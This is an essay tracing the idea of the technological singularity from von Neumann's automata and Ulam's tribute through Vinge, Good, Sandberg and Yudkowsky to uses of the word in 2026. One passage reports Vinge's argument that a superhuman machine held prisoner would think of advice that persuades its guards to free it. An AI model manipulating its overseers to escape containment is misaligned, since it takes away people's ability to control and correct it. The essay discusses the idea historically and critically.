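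In "Defense in Atomic War", a short 1955 piece on weapons research, von Neumann wrote that the overall capacity of computers had probably "nearly doubled every year" since 1945, which he noted meant a thousandfold increase in ten years. He knew of one case where the increase since 1946 had been three or four thousandfold, which works out at a doubling about every nine months. In Engelsberg Ideas' *How the information age really began*, his biographer Ananyo Bhattacharya reports that von Neumann implied in conversation that he expected the trend to continue. Bhattacharya also points out that the remark came ten years before Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every year.

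This shows that von Neumann was thinking about acceleration in computing, but yearly doubling is exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity. He also used the figure to illustrate how complicated the weapons business was becoming, then turned to ballistics.

### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann came closest to the later idea of runaway machine progress in his theory of automata, a general theory of machines and living things that process information. According to a passage from Bhattacharya's 2021 biography, quoted in Goodreads' *The Man from the Future Quotes*, he regarded this work as the crowning achievement of his later years.

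In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann described a puzzle about machines that build other machines. Animals produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms from simpler ones. Yet a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product, plus the equipment to follow that description. This would make it more complicated than anything it can build, and each generation would be simpler than the last.

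To resolve the puzzle, he imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has three components:

- **A** is a constructor. Given an instruction that describes any machine, it collects the parts and builds that machine.
- **B** is a copier, which duplicates any instruction.
- **C** is a controller. It has A build the machine described in the instruction and has B copy the instruction. Then it puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

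The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D. D can't reproduce without an instruction to work from, but it can once it contains an instruction that describes D. The constructor builds a new D, the copier duplicates the instruction, and the controller puts the duplicate inside the new D. The result is an exact copy of the original, including its instruction. The argument isn't circular, because D is fully specified before anyone writes its description.

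The machine's constructor follows the instruction, and its copier duplicates the instruction without having to interpret it. The machine therefore doesn't need to contain a description of its own description, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

The instruction can also describe an extra device, F, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. If an accident changes the part of the instruction that describes F, the machine still reproduces, and its descendants inherit the change. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation in a gene. An accident in the part that describes D would usually be fatal.

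Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can only make simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". He put this more strongly in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were not published until 1966. Above the critical size, he said, the process of machines building machines could become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

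Von Neumann's construction proves that a machine can reproduce without losing complexity. It doesn't show how complexity would increase, so it supports a narrower claim than the singularity it resembles. Von Neumann noted in 1948 that a machine can build something larger than itself only if it receives a correspondingly larger instruction, but he didn't explain where a steady supply of better instructions would come from. Random mutation is one possible source, but in nature it took billions of years. In a later, unfinished manuscript, he asked whether machines could build increasingly complicated types and said that the question needed a clearer formulation.

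The argument also does not concern intelligence or speed. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean roughly how difficult and involved a machine's operations can be, and he stressed that he had no proper definition of it. His machine follows its instruction without understanding it or trying to improve it. He did not claim that each generation would arrive sooner than the one before, and his threshold is a number of parts rather than a date.

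Ulam knew this work well. He had suggested the grid of cells that von Neumann used for a later version of the self-reproducing machine, and in the tribute he ranked the theory of automata among von Neumann's most fertile ideas. If the conversation had been about machines, Ulam would probably have mentioned them in his sentence about the singularity. Machines may have come up, but the conversation was more likely about the dangers of technology in general, the subject of the Fortune essay.

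## Vinge's singularity and how it differs

The word "singularity" became linked to thinking machines through Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone built a mind equal to a human one, things would very soon be different and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

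### The 1983 column

Vinge presented the idea in a 900-word column for the magazine Omni in January 1983. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past. He compared this turning point to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole.

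Vinge's comparison comes from physics. At the center of a black hole, Einstein's equations give infinite values, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory has stopped working there. Vinge later explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because it suggests a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to take over. He said its greatest weakness was that it made people think something becomes infinite.

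Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

The black-hole passage names neither von Neumann nor Ulam. The first documented link between their conversation and Vinge's idea is in Vinge's 1993 paper, where he "also tried to look at precursors", as he told an interviewer in 2001. This suggests he found Ulam's sentence about the singularity after he had chosen the word. But Vinge was a mathematician, and he could easily have read Ulam's tribute earlier and half remembered it.

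### The 1993 argument: building a greater mind

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium that March. His argument starts from the premise that technology will create greater-than-human intelligence, and he lists four ways this could happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network could "wake up", together with its users.
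- People could become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

Only the first of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. He thought that enhancing people, or "intelligence amplification", was very likely easier because it starts from minds that already work. The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mostly because hardware had improved steadily for decades. He would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

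One objection is that no machine can have a mind. Vinge cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can do. Even if Searle is right, his argument barely weakens the case for a singularity, because a machine might transform research without understanding anything. Penrose's argument would be a stronger objection if it were right, because it concerns what machines can do. But it has become harder to believe now that AI systems have helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from ten days in November.

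Vinge came to think that the best objection was about software. In notes from 2003, printed with a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he writes that people might build powerful enough hardware and still not manage to organize it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software.

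Vinge also described a way around the problem, which was to "teach" machines or let them develop as embryos do. Engineers have since done something like the first. They train today's leading AI models on huge amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand, and these models can do much more than most programmers in 1993 would have expected.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The next premise is that greater minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds. Vinge compares this to the arrival of human thought. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run these experiments much faster than people can would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.

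The reasoning goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

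Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with one person, but it takes thousands of people to design a modern computer and the factories that make it. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer might still be worse than the whole industry. A defender of Good can answer that software is easy to copy, so one such machine could quickly become thousands. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg similarly concludes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied.

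A harder objection is that each improvement may be more difficult to find than the last. Among the models Sandberg reviews is a simple equation that helps here:

*X*′ = *gX*^φ

*X* is the level of knowledge, *X*′ is its growth rate, and *g* is a constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Suppose *X* starts at 1 and *g* is 1. If φ is 0.5, *X* reaches 36 at time 10, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and *X* reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If φ is 2, *X* becomes infinite at time 1, which is the pole described earlier.

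Some economists reject any φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that such an equation could still describe growth well for a while, until some factor it leaves out becomes important. Vinge's argument doesn't require infinite knowledge. He writes of an "exponential runaway", and a φ of 1 would be enough for that if the doublings came quickly. A φ well below 1 would undermine his argument, because each generation of machines would then give less help in building the next. His analogy with evolution shows that a new kind of mind can be much faster than what came before it, but we can't infer the value of φ from it.

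### Where prediction fails

Vinge concludes that at this point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He distinguishes a mind that is faster than ours from one that is better in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. We would compare to a mind of the better kind as the dog compares to us.

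But people can often predict what a superior mind will achieve without knowing how. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves but knows who will win. Vinge makes such a prediction himself when he argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and says that over some years of its own time it would surely think of advice for them that would set it free. Three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the guards.

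Vinge later admitted that he had no decisive argument against critics who thought superhuman minds would be partly intelligible. He found their view increasingly plausible, though his intuition was still that such minds would be completely unintelligible. Most of what he says about the end of the human era requires only the weaker claim that the singularity would be harder to foresee than earlier changes.

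### Could it be avoided?

Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that the singularity might not "happen at all" and described what we would see in that case. Progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. He returned to the subject in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

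If the Singularity is possible, however, Vinge thinks that nobody can stop it, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. A law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This is close to von Neumann's argument that any country could gain by breaking a ban. But Vinge also says that a superhuman machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, building one first gives nobody an advantage, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. His best reply is that the earlier steps still give an advantage, and that people may not recognize the last one in advance. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

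In 2003 Vinge still thought his range of dates was reasonable, and it has four years left. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop, much as Good described. Vinge's dates were for a mind greater than ours, so faster research alone does not count, but some experts in Croxton's article think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

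### What Vinge made of Ulam's sentence

Vinge correctly attributes the wording of the singularity sentence to Ulam, writing that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" it. But he also writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which Ulam's text does not establish.

Vinge remarks, though, that von Neumann seems to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The word "still" makes von Neumann sound as if he was approaching Vinge's idea. Vinge dropped the word in his slightly changed version for the Whole Earth Review, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which presents the two men as meaning different things.

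Vinge explained the difference most clearly in the 2001 interview. He said von Neumann thought technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge agreed with that much, but his own reason was that technology would create something smarter than people.

### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" in so many senses that some tried to sort them out. Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, identified three schools of thought and distinguished a modest claim from a strong one in each.

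- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, and we can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive.
- **The event horizon.** Minds greater than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, it is absolutely unpredictable.
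- **The intelligence explosion.** Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races ahead until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky points out that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes both that we can still predict the future and that the AI won't speed up the curve.

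Sandberg lists nine meanings but groups them into much the same three categories. Like Yudkowsky, he puts Vinge under the prediction horizon, though he notes that Vinge's paper uses several meanings. Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, for example, and later in the paper says the same of the "intellectual runaway".

Accelerating change is plainly present in Ulam's sentence, which describes a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam reports only the modest claim that progress is accelerating, since he mentions no curve or date.

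Von Neumann's remark at most suggests an event horizon, a point past which nobody can predict events, and it does so mainly through the word "singularity". The claim that human affairs "could not continue" as we know them is about what will happen, and people can sometimes foresee such a break quite well. The inhabitants of a valley that engineers are about to flood know that life there will end, and they may also have a good idea of where they will live next. One of Sandberg's other meanings, a shift to new forms of organization, arguably fits the remark better because it needs no claim about prediction.

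The intelligence explosion is missing from Ulam's account, in which he mentions neither machines nor minds being improved. It does not follow from acceleration either, as another of Sandberg's models illustrates. Suppose that human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below. The machines will eventually overtake people, possibly suddenly because the range of human ability is narrow, even though nothing has accelerated. Technology could also keep accelerating for a long time without producing a greater mind, which is the glut of riches that Vinge wanted to exclude.

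### How the quotation changed

Later retellings dropped some of the caution in Ulam's sentence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the word, presented the sentence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a statement by von Neumann, and interpreted it partly as saying that human progress is exponential. Ulam's sentence does not include that claim. Kurzweil also used the word in his own way, describing the Singularity in Edge's *The Singularity* as a merger between human and machine intelligence.

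Sandberg's two papers show how easily Ulam's wording can change. In 2009 he quoted the sentence in full and credited it to Ulam. Two years later, in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, he wrote that von Neumann and Ulam had talked in the 1950s about how accelerating progress "would lead to" an essential singularity. Ulam wrote only that it "gives the appearance of approaching" one, and he gave no date for the conversation. Sandberg also placed the conversation between an 1872 novel that raised fears of machines outthinking people and Good's intelligence explosion, so a reader would naturally assume it was about machines too.

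Reference works simplified it further. An old encyclopedia text, reposted on a blog as *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics*, credits von Neumann with the "first use of the term" in this context, citing Ulam's summary as evidence. Some online timelines date von Neumann's remark to 1958, a year after his death. Other accounts are more careful. Miessler's *What the Singularity Actually Means* attributes the 1958 tribute to Ulam and argues that the word refers to the limits of prediction, so it makes no sense to announce that the singularity is close because a machine has passed some test.

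These changes matter because von Neumann was a founder of modern computing. They turn a hedged report of an undated conversation about technology into his forecast, and readers who know what "singularity" means today will assume that he was forecasting superhuman AI.

### The word in 2026

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the introduction he published with it in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that we are evidently in the early stages of the singularity and that his listeners should expect "significant, rapid change". Despite the lecture's title, he is mostly describing accelerating change. He spoke about how humanity could share the benefits of AI if it used foresight, which would be useless if the future were absolutely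 unpredictable.

Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, used the word in a similar way in July 2026. He said that we are now in the singularity but described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point, whereas Vinge saw the arrival of a greater mind as the tipping point.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders believe AI now drives change too fast for people to keep up. Of the current meanings of "singularity", this is probably the closest to Ulam's sentence. The article appeared in Fortune, which published von Neumann's essay in 1955.

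Researchers who mean Good's feedback loop often use his term instead, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper on the problems such rapid progress would bring, from new weapons to the rights of digital beings. Vinge's meaning is also still in use. According to the VentureBeat article, we have crossed a threshold but are "not yet in a post-human Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and must interpret the machines' results.
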